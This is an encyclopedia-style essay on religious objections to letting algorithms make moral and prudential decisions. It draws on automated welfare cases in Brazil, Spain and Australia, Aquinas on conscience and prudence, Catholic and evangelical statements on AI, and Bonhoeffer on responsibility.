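# Religious objections to delegating moral and prudential judgment to algorithms

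## The objection and who makes it

Religious objections to algorithmic judgment are arguments from within a religious tradition that humans, not machines, should make certain decisions about human lives. Catholic, Protestant, Jewish and Muslim writers have made these arguments about criminal sentences, welfare payments, medical treatment and rulings of religious law itself. They draw on conscience, accountability before God, the qualifications of a judge and the duty of mercy, all ideas much older than computers. These writers share many secular worries about biased or faulty software, but they would still object if the software were fair and accurate. Discussions often fail to separate the two objections.

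### A refused pension

In February 2025 Josélia de Brito, a 55-year-old former sugarcane worker from a remote town in north-eastern Brazil, claimed her retirement pension through Meu INSS, the app of the national social security institute (INSS), and was instantly refused. As Rest of World reported in *Brazil's AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025), the system had identified her as a man. Rural women in Brazil can retire at 55 and rural men at 60, so the error presumably made her look five years too young. De Brito cannot read and relied on her daughter to file her claims. An appeal would have gone through the same app, where claimants wait 278 days on average for an answer. But de Brito had a contact at the National Confederation of Workers in Agriculture, and her case went straight to the institute's directors, who found the mistake. Her pension came through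 in March.

The software and the officials both make mistakes. Brazil's federal audit court judged that 13.2% of the refusals officials issued in 2023 were improper, against 10.94% of those the software issued in the first five months of 2024, the news agency Folhapress reported. The comparison probably makes the software look better than it is, because officials get the complicated files and work to productivity targets, and because the auditors found inconsistencies that could have led to a wrongful refusal in a further 28.64% of the automatic analyses. Even so, the obvious complaint about the app, that it makes mistakes, also applies to officials, whose refusals were improper at least as often.

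A religious critic can grant all of this and still object. Suppose the database had recorded de Brito's sex correctly, and she had fallen a few months short of the farm work the law requires. The refusal would then have been correct, but it would have gone to a woman who had worked in the fields since her teens, and who has a herniated disc, scoliosis and fibromyalgia, without any official knowing that she had applied. The critic holds that even a correct refusal needs a person who has considered her case and can answer for the result, to her and (in the religious version) to God. De Brito called the repeated denial of her earlier sick-pay claims "a humiliation", though she was not making a theological point.

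### Automated decisions, delegation and decision support

In an automated decision, a computer takes data about a person, applies rules that people wrote or a statistical model fitted to past cases, and produces a result that takes effect. The technology can be simple. BOSCO, the Spanish program that handles applications for a discount on electricity bills, checks whether a customer meets the legal requirements, using data that the electricity companies submit, according to Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022). Meu INSS also uses some machine learning to read the documents that claimants upload. For the arguments that follow, the system's sophistication usually matters less than where the human being stands in relation to it.

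*Delegation* means letting a system's output decide a case and take effect without a person judging the case first. *Decision support* means that a system informs or recommends, and a person judges the case and decides. Spain's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in September 2025, when it ordered the government to release BOSCO's source code. According to Civio (2025), the transparency organisation that brought the case, the judges took into account that the program decides automatically rather than supporting a decision, and that it gives applicants no reasons. They also noted a "multiplier effect", in which one error in the code can deny thousands of people a benefit, whereas a clerk's mistake harms one.

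Legislators and programmers judged a class of cases in advance, but none of them judged de Brito's own claim. One could still argue that people decided it, since legislators set the conditions for a pension and officials approved the program that applies them. INSS makes roughly this defence, telling Rest of World that its automation follows the legal criteria and mirrors the standards of conventional analysis. The argument has some force when the question is who bears responsibility for the system.

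A process that involves an official can still be delegation rather than decision support. Under Australia's rules for unemployed people, an official determines whether a job seeker has persistently failed to meet requirements, such as attending appointments, without a reasonable excuse. Until 2022 the law then obliged the official to reduce or cancel the person's payment. An amendment that April required the official to consider the person's circumstances before deciding whether to cancel, but nobody updated the computer system, which went on cancelling payments automatically. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, found that 964 people lost their income support as a result. Officials had recorded the failures that triggered the cancellations but had not exercised the new discretion, according to a passage of the findings that Information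 Age quoted in *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits*. (The headline figure includes 45 people whose payments the system cancelled after the department had ordered a pause.) The system therefore settled the one question the law had reserved for human judgment, which was whether the person should lose the money.

### Performance and standing

The *objection from performance* is that machines should not decide because they make errors, reproduce bias, and reach results in ways no one can see. The *objection from standing* is that machines should not decide because they are not the kind of thing that may decide, however good their decisions. Asking whether a better machine would resolve the objection is a quick way to tell which one someone is making. Correcting the sex field in a database, retraining a biased model, or publishing the source code weakens the objection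 from performance but not the objection from standing.

Religious writers object both to how well algorithms perform and to their standing to make judgments, often within a few pages. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, warns that medical AI is open to bias and that its errors can multiply into wider social inequality. Any public health researcher could raise this objection about performance. The note also objects on grounds of standing, because a human being, unlike a machine, is "truly a moral agent", meaning someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. A footnote adds that even a future general AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain merely functional, so progress is not expected to overturn this second objection.

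Other sentences are harder to classify, such as the Vatican's statement that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". The word "currently" makes this sound like a claim about the state of the technology, which a later system might disprove. But the surrounding paragraphs, on the body and on a personal history of moral formation, read much more like an argument that no computer could ever exercise moral discernment.

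The two objections are also easy to confuse because the absence of a person and a mistake tend to occur together. INSS auditors examined 261 automatic refusals and found that 110 were based on claimants' form answers that contradicted their own attachments or the official register. A person reviewing the claim might have noticed the contradiction and asked about it, but a better form might also have flagged it. If the form would have worked just as well, the complaint was about performance.

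Complaints about missing judgment need not be religious. The Australian Ombudsman could object because the law required someone to consider the circumstances of the 964 people and no one had. The Ombudsman did not have to show that any of them deserved to keep their payments. But this legal complaint depends on a discretion that Parliament created in 2022 and could abolish. The religious form of the objection from standing is meant to hold whatever a parliament enacts, and traditions differ in how they justify that broader claim.

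If the objection is sound, it also has the awkward consequence that a machine's correct refusal is open to a criticism that doesn't apply to a clerk's mistaken one. A claimant who mainly wants her pension may find these priorities strange. De Brito's nearest INSS office was a four-hour bus ride away, and she was relieved at first to have the app.

### The main texts and whom they bind

The Catholic Church is the only one of these communities with a single office that teaches for all its members, and it has produced two of the main documents. The Holy See's departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et Nova* on 28 January 2025, two weeks after Pope Francis approved the text and ordered its publication. The departments intended it especially for those who hand on the faith, including parents, teachers, pastors and bishops.

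The second document, Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), addresses AI and ranks higher because it is an encyclical, a letter of papal teaching issued in the pope's own name. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026 and made it public ten days later. In a commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro (2026) describes this as a move from a departmental document to the full weight of papal social teaching. He expects Catholics to look back on the earlier note as the groundwork for the encyclical.

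The Church asks Catholics to give such teaching religious assent, a sincere readiness to accept it that falls short of the assent of faith required for dogma. General principles carry more authority than their application to particular circumstances, on which faithful Catholics may have more room to differ. Leo describes the Church's social doctrine as offering principles, criteria for judgment and guidelines for action. It is not a legal code, so a Catholic government minister who automates a pension system breaks no church law. For non-Catholics, both documents have only the force of their arguments, and Leo writes that he wants a dialogue with everyone.

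How strongly a sentence binds also depends on more than the rank of the document it appears in. *Antiqua et Nova* rules out delegating decisions about patients' treatment but only urges caution about delegating social and economic decisions, the kind de Brito faced.

Judaism has no counterpart to the papacy. The fullest Jewish treatment among the main texts is a responsum, a written answer to a question of halakhah (Jewish religious law), by the American rabbi Daniel Nevins. It surveys machine ethics alongside Jewish legal discussions of agency and damages. *Artificial Intelligence*, Nevins's short summary of his own work, notes that the Committee on Jewish Law and Standards approved the responsum on 19 June 2019. The committee guides the Conservative movement, which stands between Orthodoxy and Reform, and Orthodox Jews do not recognise its authority. Its approval makes a position a recognised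 option for Conservative rabbis, but each rabbi still decides questions of Jewish law for their own community, and the committee can approve papers that contradict one another. Conservative rabbis may therefore adopt Nevins's conclusion that a human must remain responsible, above all in matters of life and death, and other Jews may find it persuasive, but it would be wrong to cite it as what Judaism teaches.

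The situation in Islam is similar, except that no single authority speaks for all Muslims. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is a council of scholars that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of 57 states. Fiqh is the human scholarship that derives rulings from Islamic law. The Academy adopted *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) at a session in Doha on 4–8 May 2025 and posted it that November. Muslim jurists take the Academy's resolutions seriously, but the resolutions don't bind governments or individual believers. Sunni Islam has no central teaching office, and most Shia Muslims choose which of several senior jurists to follow.

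Resolution 258 contains no objection to delegated judgment. It declares AI permissible by default, subject to six conditions, and does not address who should decide. The omission does not imply approval, since the council also asked for a study of whether AI could have legal personality and for further symposiums on the ethics. Still, Muslim writers who do object are making their own case from older sources and cannot cite this resolution as support.

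Protestants are even more dispersed. The best-known evangelical text is *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission published in April 2019 with the signatures of several dozen pastors, scholars and church leaders. The commission is the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Southern Baptist congregations govern themselves, so even they are free to ignore the statement, and Lutherans, Anglicans and Pentecostals have no institutional tie to it. It commits its signatories, but anyone else has reason to follow it only if they find its reading of scripture convincing.

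All five texts welcome some uses of AI. Leo writes that Christian humanism embraces technology "with gratitude and realism". Nevins accepts that autonomous machines may give people valuable help in making and carrying out momentous decisions, and the evangelical signatories treat medical advances that use AI as a gift of God's grace. The default rule in Resolution 258 implies that the burden of justification falls first on those who would forbid AI. *Antiqua et Nova* gives the most detail, with examples ranging from diagnosis to disaster relief. It also suggests that AI could help organisations identify people in need, which is close to the Brazilian case. A program that searched the records for rural workers who had reached pensionable age and passed their names to an official would fit that description.

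## Conscience and prudence in Catholic moral theology

The Catholic version of the objection from standing rests on conscience and prudence, which both concern how a person gets from general moral knowledge to a particular act. The Church's account of both comes largely from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican friar, who discusses them at length in his *Summa Theologiae*. The Vatican uses his vocabulary when it writes that only the human being, not the machine, can follow the voice of conscience and discern "with prudence".

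### Conscience as a judgment

In Catholic theology, conscience is a person's own judgment of reason about whether a particular act is right or wrong. Aquinas describes it as an application of knowledge to an act (*Summa Theologiae* 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6). For example, someone knows that lying is wrong, notices that what she is about to tell her employer is a lie, and concludes that she must not say it. In everyday English, "conscience" often means a feeling, such as guilt. Guilt may accompany the judgment that an act is wrong, but a person can also feel guilty without making that judgment. A son who moves his mother into a nursing home may feel guilty even though his conscience is clear, because he has correctly judged that he did the best thing for her.

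Conscience also differs from moral knowledge. Aquinas used the word *synderesis* for our standing grasp of the most basic moral principles, such as that we should pursue good and avoid evil. According to *Elements of Moral Theology*, a manual hosted online by the Jacques Maritain Center, conscience is the act of applying what we know of good and evil to our own conduct, correctly or not. A chatbot can recite moral principles and apply them to other people's cases, but on the Catholic view this is not conscience, because the chatbot has no conduct of its own to judge.

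The best-known modern description of conscience is in *Gaudium et spes* (1965), the Second Vatican Council's *Pastoral Constitution on the Church in the Modern World*. It calls conscience a person's "most secret core and sanctuary", where he is alone with God and finds a law that he did not impose on himself. Some later theologians stressed the privacy of this sanctuary and concluded that conscience creatively decides what to do in each situation, with moral norms as little more than a general perspective. John Paul II rejected this view in his 1993 encyclical *Veritatis splendor*. He insisted that conscience makes judgments rather than "decisions", because a judgment must conform to a truth that the person did not invent.

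Conscience involves more than following rules. John Paul II wrote that a person must know God's law in general but also needs a "connaturality" with the good, an affinity for it that grows through practicing the virtues. The idea seems to be that an honest person can often tell what honesty requires in an awkward case before she can explain why.

Aquinas held that a mistaken conscience still binds. If a man sincerely believes that he must not pick up a leaf, and picks it up anyway, he has chosen what he took to be evil. His will is bad even though the leaf doesn't matter. Aquinas applied this to graver errors, including the belief that faith in Christ is evil. But obeying a mistaken conscience doesn't always excuse a person. He is excused if he made an honest mistake about the circumstances and wasn't negligent. If he chose his ignorance, or neglected to learn something he had a duty to know,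 he is still to blame, and he can avoid doing wrong by correcting the mistake.

Conscience binds even people who often judge badly, so its authority doesn't depend on a good track record, and a machine could not take its place merely by being right more often. However, Aquinas's point about negligence could support a duty to consult a machine. If someone could have corrected a factual mistake in seconds by asking a reliable system, failing to ask might be as culpable as failing to open a reference book.

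### Prudence and its three acts

Prudence is the virtue of finding the good to be done in a particular situation and choosing the right means to it. The English word has since narrowed to mean caution. In *Prudence, considered in itself*, Aquinas adopts Aristotle's definition, "right reason applied to action", and divides prudence into three acts. Taking counsel is inquiring into the facts, the options and the reasons. Judging is deciding which option is right. Commanding is reason directing the person to act on that decision. Aquinas ranks command highest because prudence exists for the sake of acting, so someone who deliberates and judges well but then does nothing has failed at its main task.

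Aquinas compares prudence with craft. A carpenter who spoils a joint on purpose is a better carpenter than one who spoils it by accident, but a person who knowingly does wrong is less prudent than one who does wrong by mistake. In *The Distinctions Among the Intellectual Virtues*, another part of the *Summa*, he traces the difference to the will. We judge a craft by its product, not the maker's motives. Prudent reasoning, however, starts from a person's ends much as a proof starts from axioms, so someone who wants the wrong things reasons from the wrong premises. A robber who picks efficient means to a bad end has only a counterfeit of prudence. If moral judgment were a craft, the quality of the results would do much to settle who, or what, should do it.

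Prudence also has to deal with particulars, which vary without limit. Ordinary cases call for *synesis*, good judgment by the common rules. For cases that those rules don't fit, Aquinas adds a separate virtue, *gnome*, in *The virtues which are connected with prudence*. In his example, one must normally return what someone has left for safekeeping, but it would be wrong to return it to an enemy of one's country. A person with *gnome* recognises the exception and judges it by a higher principle than the rule. Catholic theology also recognises a gift of the Holy Spirit, likewise called counsel, for cases in which even prudence that comes from grace leaves a person hesitant, as the Dominican theologian Réginald Garrigou-Lagrange writes in *The Moral Virtues*.

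Aquinas makes the readiness to be taught, which the 1947 translation of his *Summa Theologica* calls "docility", a part of prudence. He argues that cases vary too much for one person to consider them all in a lifetime, so people should listen above all to the old and experienced. Even the learned, he adds, need to be docile in some respects.

Other people can therefore do much of a person's counsel-taking and offer their own verdicts and reasons, although these become the person's judgment only when he accepts them. Command is the hardest to share. Aquinas thinks rulers and superiors need prudence to give orders well, but a subordinate is a rational being who also commands himself when he obeys. In a disputed question on *Conscience*, Aquinas argues that conscience binds more than a superior's command in otherwise indifferent matters, so even a monk's obedience depends on his own conscience.

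### Asking a chatbot about a friend's theft

Suppose a woman learns that a friend she works with at a shop has been taking money from the till, and she asks a chatbot whether to report him.

Most of what the chatbot can do for her belongs to counsel. It can ask whether a colleague is under suspicion for the missing money, suggest that she talk to her friend before going to anyone else, and explain what employers usually expect of staff in her position. A sensible aunt would do much the same, perhaps less thoroughly. But the chatbot has only the woman's typed account of the situation. If she leaves out that she and the friend are competing for the same promotion, its advice will be for a slightly different case, whereas the aunt might already know about the promotion.

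Suppose the chatbot recommends that she speak to him first and report him if he hasn't repaid the money within a week. This is counsel. It becomes her own judgment when she weighs it against what she knows of him and the shop and concludes that it is right, even though the idea came from the chatbot. If she acts on it while still unsure that it is right, then on John Paul II's account her own conscience condemns her, even if the advice was good.

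The case may also call for *gnome*, the ability to judge well when ordinary rules don't fit. An employee who knows that her friend has stolen money from work should normally tell the manager. But if the manager has been forcing her friend to take the money, she would be reporting the theft to the person responsible for it. A chatbot could well recognize this problem if she described it, but she would first have to notice that her friend's odd remark about the manager was worth mentioning.

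Then she has to start the conversation herself, though the chatbot can draft her opening sentence and remind her on Thursday. People often get this far and put it off. Aquinas gives this as a reason why good judgment is not enough and a virtue of commanding well must follow it.

She could avoid all this by giving an AI agent access to her messages and telling it to report the friend if it thinks fit. That would be delegation, because no one would have judged the case before the report went out. The Vatican holds that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated, so she would still be responsible. If the agent accused the wrong man, Aquinas's treatment of mistaken conscience suggests that she would have some excuse if she could not have known, but very little if five minutes' checking would have cleared him.

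### The argument and its premises

Neither the Vatican nor Leo XIV sets the argument out in steps, but one can reconstruct it from *Antiqua et Nova* and *Magnifica Humanitas*, with Aquinas supplying some of what they take for granted:

1. A fully good act requires the agent's own judgment that it is right.
2. That judgment requires freedom, experience of life and love of the good.
3. Machines have none of these.
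4. Therefore no one can hand that judgment over to a machine.

Aquinas argues that a man needs prudence of his own even if he can act on someone else's good advice. He says that the action of a man who relies on such advice is "not yet altogether perfect", because the man does something good but isn't living well in the full sense. John Paul II similarly claims that a good act doesn't contribute to a person's moral growth if he doesn't recognise it as good.

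Both claims are too narrow to support the objection to machines, because the loss they describe falls on the person who acts. If a miser gives money to a beggar only because an app told him to, the money still helps the beggar, though the miser is no better for giving it. The premise therefore has to be about a *fully* good act. It is plausible as an account of what makes a life go well, but it does not show that other people do worse when someone follows a machine. It also allows a good deal of help. Aquinas says that people who depend on others' advice can, with grace, at least recognise that they need it and tell good advice from bad. Choosing carefully whom to trust is already a use of one's own judgment.

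The conditions for judgment are not equally strong. Freedom is the least controversial, since people can hardly answer for a verdict they could not help giving. Experience is more doubtful, because Aquinas and the Vatican mean different things by it. For Aquinas, prudence needs experience because it requires knowing what happens in most cases, which people learn from many memories. A statistical model trained on millions of cases seems to meet that standard fairly well. The Vatican means the effect of living through something, and its examples are falling ill, reconciling with someone and watching a sunset. No database supplies that kind of experience, but it isn't obvious that every sound judgment depends on it. For example, a magistrate who has never gone hungry can rule fairly on the theft of a loaf of bread, even if hunger would have taught her something.

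Love of the good matters most, because Aquinas holds that the whole process of reasoning starts from what a person wants. A system that produced the right verdict without caring about anything would resemble a carpenter, who can be skilled whatever his motives. Someone who thinks that only results count will reject this account of moral judgment, but for those who accept it, better results do not answer the objection.

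Leo is most emphatic in claiming that machines lack all three. He writes that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, do not mature through relationships, and do not know "from within" what love or responsibility mean. In his view, they have no moral conscience because they neither judge good and evil nor bear responsibility for consequences. He describes what developers call learning as statistical adaptation, which can be very effective without any inner growth.

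Just before this, Leo warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and that even the people who design these systems don't know much of what happens inside them. His confidence about what is missing inside them is therefore a little surprising. The best defence is probably that he is arguing from what kind of thing a machine is, rather than from an inspection of its workings. Aquinas briefly makes a similar argument about tools. He says that artefacts do not have dominion over their acts. If they did, we would ask the knife to act well, instead of asking the craftsman to make a good knife. On that view, the main question is whether an AI agent's acts are ever its own, and it is hard to see what benchmark could show that they were.

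Catholic statements have also become firmer on this point, at least in wording. The Vatican's note of January 2025 described AI as "currently" unable to replicate moral discernment. Ten days later, Andrea Tornielli omitted that qualification from *AI* (2025), his summary for the Vatican newspaper. Leo's denial that machines have a conscience has no such qualification either.

### Confessors, experts and machines

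Catholics are used to taking moral direction from others. They ask confessors for advice, members of religious orders promise obedience to their superiors, and the Second Vatican Council told the faithful to attend carefully to Church teaching when forming their consciences. This raises the question of why they may not also defer to a well-made chatbot.

Some of the people who guide Catholics in moral matters hold an office. A superior can give an order and a confessor can absolve because the Church has authorised them to, and this authority depends little on their intelligence. Making a chatbot more intelligent would therefore bring it no closer to holding such an office. John Paul II grounds the Church's moral teaching in a mandate from Christ, and adds that this teaching brings to light truths the Christian conscience should already possess.

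Experts are different because people defer to them for their knowledge. A Catholic who asks an accountant whether a scheme amounts to tax evasion wants competence, and an equally competent machine would serve her about as well. Aquinas concedes that a virtuous man may deliberate badly about trade or warfare, so virtue does not replace expertise.

Moral advisers are the difficult case, because it can be right to follow moral advice without understanding the reasons for it. Aquinas quotes with approval Aristotle's view that we should heed even the undemonstrated opinions of experienced and prudent people. But he trusts them because they have "acquired a sane understanding of the ends in practical matters", meaning that they have learned what is worth wanting. Someone who takes her aunt's word about the theft is relying partly on the aunt's concern for her and for the friend. If the Vatican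 and Leo are right, the chatbot has no such concern. It pursues goals that people assigned to it, and Leo warns that because it seems objective, its users can easily overlook the cultural assumptions of those who designed and trained it.

Sound counsel doesn't necessarily require an inner life. A proverb has none, and neither does a printed guide to examining one's conscience. The people who wrote them did, but people also wrote the text from which chatbots learn. Aquinas also separates good advice from a good adviser. He observes that many people take counsel well without having the sense to judge well, and he allows that sinners can deliberate soundly about some particular good. But he denies that sinners, as sinners, have *euboulia*, the virtue of deliberating well, and Garrigou-Lagrange holds that counsel needs a virtuous disposition, though command needs it more. Those passages concern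 the character of the person deliberating, and a bad person's advice may still be correct.

Because an algorithm has no inner life, its users have one less reason to trust advice they can't check. They have to do more of the checking themselves, which is a problem because the people who most need moral advice are often the least able to assess it.

Neither the Vatican nor Leo forbids anyone to ask a machine for moral advice. Leo allows that its imitation of friendly counsel can be "at times genuinely helpful", but he cautions that habitually reaching for ready-made answers can weaken a person's own judgment. The Vatican also advises users not to become overly dependent on AI for their decisions. Aquinas's psychology supports this caution, since he thinks that people acquire prudence by exercising it, and someone who always asks a machine first may get too little practice. But the effect presumably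 depends on how the machine responds, and one that replied with good questions might give its users more practice than they would otherwise get.

### Disagreement among Christian scholars

In *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?*, the theologian Ximian Xu (2024) considered a proposed "Socratic" artificial moral adviser, which would help users reason instead of telling them what to do. Xu judged it by Aquinas's theology of virtue and found it less virtuous than a human being, because it lacks both the subject of virtue, roughly the kind of soul that virtues perfect, and virtue's ultimate end, which for Aquinas is God. This is a strong reason not to call the adviser virtuous but a weaker reason not to use it, since Aquinas would say much the same of a good book.

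In *Virtuous AI?*, the Dominican philosopher Mariusz Tabaczek (2024) is slightly more open to the idea of virtuous AI. He doubts that anyone could build an AI with properly human virtues, but thinks a virtuous "weak AI", without a human-like mind, might be possible. He then asks whether we should apply terms that philosophers developed for human dispositions to artefacts at all. A "virtuous" program in this sense might be more like Aquinas's well-made knife than a prudent person.

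Alexander Filipović (2025), professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna, criticizes the Vatican more directly in a commentary also titled *Antiqua et Nova*. He praises the note's account of human beings as embodied and relational, but argues that its attempt to separate the human from the technical overlooks that people only ever approach the true and the good with the help of technologies and other tools of knowledge. He suggests that if truth is relational, relationships with machines can help us understand it.

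Filipović does not propose that machines should judge for us, and he notes that the Vatican isn't hostile to technology. But his point implies that a person's "own" judgment cannot be unaided. Aquinas would probably accept this, since his discussion of prudence includes four tips for improving memory. As the help gets better, however, it becomes harder to tell whether a person has been persuaded or has merely gone along with it.

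AI companies have since joined the debate. In March 2026 the Angelicum, the Dominican university in Rome, held a two-day conference on whether AI can be "a tool for virtue". OSV News' *Can AI be a tool for virtue?* reported the conference alongside the AI company Anthropic's claim to be building virtuous AI. One speaker, Father Gové, said such companies were now inviting theologians and philosophers to engage with their ideas.

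### When the judgment concerns someone else

The argument from conscience works best for people deciding what to do themselves. In that case, it proves more than its proponents usually conclude. If a good act requires my own judgment, then I cannot substitute my brother's judgment either, however free, experienced and loving he is, and the shortcomings of machines add nothing to the argument.

By Aquinas's standard, an official who approves whatever the computer recommends, without thinking, acts badly. But when an app refuses a claim by itself, as with Josélia de Brito's pension, there is no official whose act could fall short of that standard. The scheme's designers did act, and they may have acted prudently, because Aquinas extends prudence to governing many people and expects rulers to use general rules as well as individual orders.

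The argument applies to her case only with the further premise that a particular person ought to judge whether to refuse someone her livelihood. If a critic grants that premise, the machine's lack of freedom and love of the good matters a great deal, because it means the machine cannot be that person. Leo supplies part of the premise when he objects to algorithms that select who is worthy "without anyone bearing responsibility for that judgment". He is concerned there with who must answer for the decision, which Aquinas's account of how a prudent person decides does not settle.

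## Personal answerability to God in Protestant ethics

Protestant writers on AI usually start by asking who must answer for a decision. They often cite Romans 14:12, where Paul tells the Christians in Rome that each of them will give an account of himself to God. Catholics also believe that each person will answer to God, but the Protestant Reformers denied that a pope, a council or a religious superior could decide for a believer what God required.

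### Luther and the Westminster Confession

In April 1521 an assembly of the Holy Roman Empire at Worms ordered Martin Luther to retract his books. He refused unless scripture or plain reason convinced him, because his conscience was "captive to the Word of God". He thought that scripture bound him and that neither pope nor emperor could release him, so he was not claiming a right to his own opinion. Two years later, in *Temporal Authority*, he wrote that one person can no more believe for another than go to heaven or hell for him.

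In the same treatise, Luther limited what the state may command. In an extract titled *Only God rules over the soul*, he writes that earthly government has laws that reach "no further than to life and property and external affairs". Pensions and prison sentences fall well within that limit, so Josélia de Brito could not use Luther to argue that the Brazilian state had trespassed on her soul. His doctrine applies more to the officials, who still have consciences while they do the state's work.

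The Westminster Confession, which English and Scottish clergy drew up in the 1640s, is still the doctrinal standard of many Presbyterian churches. According to *Westminster Confession of Faith Chapter 20*, "God alone is lord of the conscience", and requiring "an absolute and blind obedience" destroys liberty of conscience and reason. The clergy had human superiors in mind. An earlier wording, which Christianity Today's *Christian and His Conscience* quotes, condemns those who demand such obedience "unto superiors". A department that told its staff to enter whatever the computer recommended, without question, would be demanding similar obedience.

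But the Confession offers those staff only limited protection. It frees the conscience from any human command that contradicts scripture. Where a command goes beyond scripture, it frees the conscience only in matters of faith or worship. An instruction to follow the software on housing claims doesn't obviously contradict scripture and doesn't concern worship. Robert Shaw, a nineteenth-century Scottish minister, read the principle more broadly in a commentary hosted on SermonIndex. He held that conscience is subject to God alone in all matters of "faith and duty", which would presumably include an official's duties at work.

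In Protestant ethics, a person must answer to God for his life whether he is wise or foolish. Aquinas's account of prudence, by contrast, concerns how well a person judges, which depends on training and experience. The Protestant objection to delegating judgment therefore applies even to a machine with excellent judgment, because God would still call the person to account rather than the machine.

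### The evangelical statement of 2019

Each of the twelve articles in *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* pairs an affirmation with a denial. In Article 3, the signatories approve of AI that can "inform and aid" people as they reason and make moral decisions, in the wording quoted by Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). But they deny that humans "can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to any AI "that will ever be created". They hold that technology "is not a moral agent" and that humans alone bear responsibility for moral decisions. God will judge only human beings, they write, both for their own actions and for those of their tools.

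The denial covers every future AI, so it is an objection from standing. It is also a little puzzling, because if nobody *can* cede accountability, there seems to be no need to add that nobody *should*. The most sensible reading is probably that accountability and responsibilities differ. God will hold people to account whatever they do, but they can still neglect a responsibility, such as a duty to look into someone's case, by leaving it to a machine. The signatories don't specify which responsibilities they mean. Russell Moore, who then led the commission that issued the statement, warned at its launch of "the temptation to outsource moral decisions to algorithms" (Strode 2019, *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*). He seems to worry about the outsourcing itself, not only about people who later deny responsibility for it.

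The article on medicine welcomes better diagnosis and treatment, under the usual principles of medical ethics. It rejects utilitarian ways of distributing health care that override human dignity, but it doesn't require a doctor to make each decision. The article on war is stricter. It requires human oversight or review of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables, and denies that anyone can delegate moral culpability in war to a machine.

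Tripp Parker, a machine learning manager at Amazon, signed the statement but told Christianity Today that it was somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the work of developing AI. This is a serious gap because the statement places all the responsibility on the people who build and use these systems. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of AI and Faith, found the statement stronger on theology than on the practical problems of new technology.

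### Later Protestant statements

The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which delegates adopted at their 2023 annual meeting, declares that the Fall has affected the development and use of these tools. It also concedes that the tools will "even surpass human ability in particular ways". This concession does little to weaken the delegates' view of human worth, because they base that worth on a status God grants and not on what people can do.

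The resolution makes humans responsible for the "development and use" of AI, while the 2019 signatories wrote of responsibility for "moral decision making". The difference may be accidental, but someone could satisfy the resolution's wording by choosing a system carefully and supervising it well. Richard Land, a former head of the ethics commission, explained in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that such resolutions are "not binding on the conscience" of any Southern Baptist.

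The *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) for the Southern Baptists' June meeting in Orlando included no resolution on AI itself, though one denied that digital tools can replace the personal ministry of pastors. Also in June, Southern Baptist leaders published Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which develops this point for preaching, counselling and the rest of a minister's work.

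Other Protestant churches have mostly taken up different questions or are still studying the subject. The Church of England's governing synod passed a motion on AI in February 2024, but it concerned the dignity of work (Church of England, *Synod affirms work key human dignity and purpose face AI revolution*, 2024). In June 2026, the council of Canada's Anglican church voted to appoint a working group to draft terms of reference for a task force, which will establish "guiding virtues" for using generative AI (Frankling, *Task force to consider church AI policy*, 2026). The language of virtues is closer to Aquinas than to the Southern Baptists.

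The Missouri Synod, a conservative American Lutheran church, adopted a resolution on uses of AI in July 2026 with 96.21% of the vote, according to LCMS Reporter's *Convention news Monday July 20*. The Presbyterian Church in America, a Reformed church, has asked a committee of seven elders to report on AI by 2028. byFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Study Committee Members Announced* lists the chapters of the Westminster Confession that the committee should particularly consider, which cover creation, God's covenant with humanity, and the church, but not conscience. The committee may also consider how church courts should assess AI-generated evidence.

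The World Council of Churches, whose members include Orthodox as well as Protestant churches, has concentrated on governments and companies. In 2023 its central committee asked member churches to press for regulation and "accountability frameworks" (World Council of Churches, *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI*). In June 2026 the council signed a call to halt the use of AI in military targeting, including decision support (World Council of Churches, *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*, 2026). The evangelical signatories of 2019 would allow such decision support under human oversight.

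Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, the German Lutheran bishop who moderates the World Council of Churches' central committee, calls responsibility "an indispensable dimension of our relationship to God" in the council's *WCC central committee moderator addresses human dignity and artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Bonhoeffer on responsibility and guilt

Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German Lutheran pastor, worked out in detail what such responsibility might demand. He drafted his *Ethics* between 1940 and 1943, while he belonged to a circle conspiring against Hitler, and the Nazis hanged him in April 1945. The conspirators lied constantly and some planned a killing, and Bonhoeffer did not think their good cause made them innocent.

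Bonhoeffer starts from *Stellvertretung*, which means acting in another person's place. A father works, plans and sometimes fights for his children, so he can't live as though his only task were to avoid doing wrong himself. Someone who acts for others has to weigh the actual situation and risk a decision, without a rule that guarantees he is right. Sometimes he will incur guilt whatever he does. Bonhoeffer argues that a responsible person accepts this guilt instead of letting others suffer so that he can stay innocent, as Christ took on the guilt of others out of love for them.

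Bonhoeffer takes an example from Immanuel Kant, who held that a man must answer truthfully even when a murderer asks whether his friend is hiding in the house. Bonhoeffer thinks that a man who refuses to lie here is putting his own clean record ahead of his friend's life. In his view, the man should lie and admit that the lie makes him guilty. Other people may excuse him because he had no choice, but before God he can only hope for mercy.

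Bonhoeffer wasn't writing about computers, but his account suggests an argument about them:

1. Deciding responsibly for other people includes being ready to bear guilt for the decision.
2. Only someone who can do wrong and receive forgiveness can bear guilt.
3. A machine can do neither.
4. Therefore a machine cannot take the place of a person who decides responsibly.

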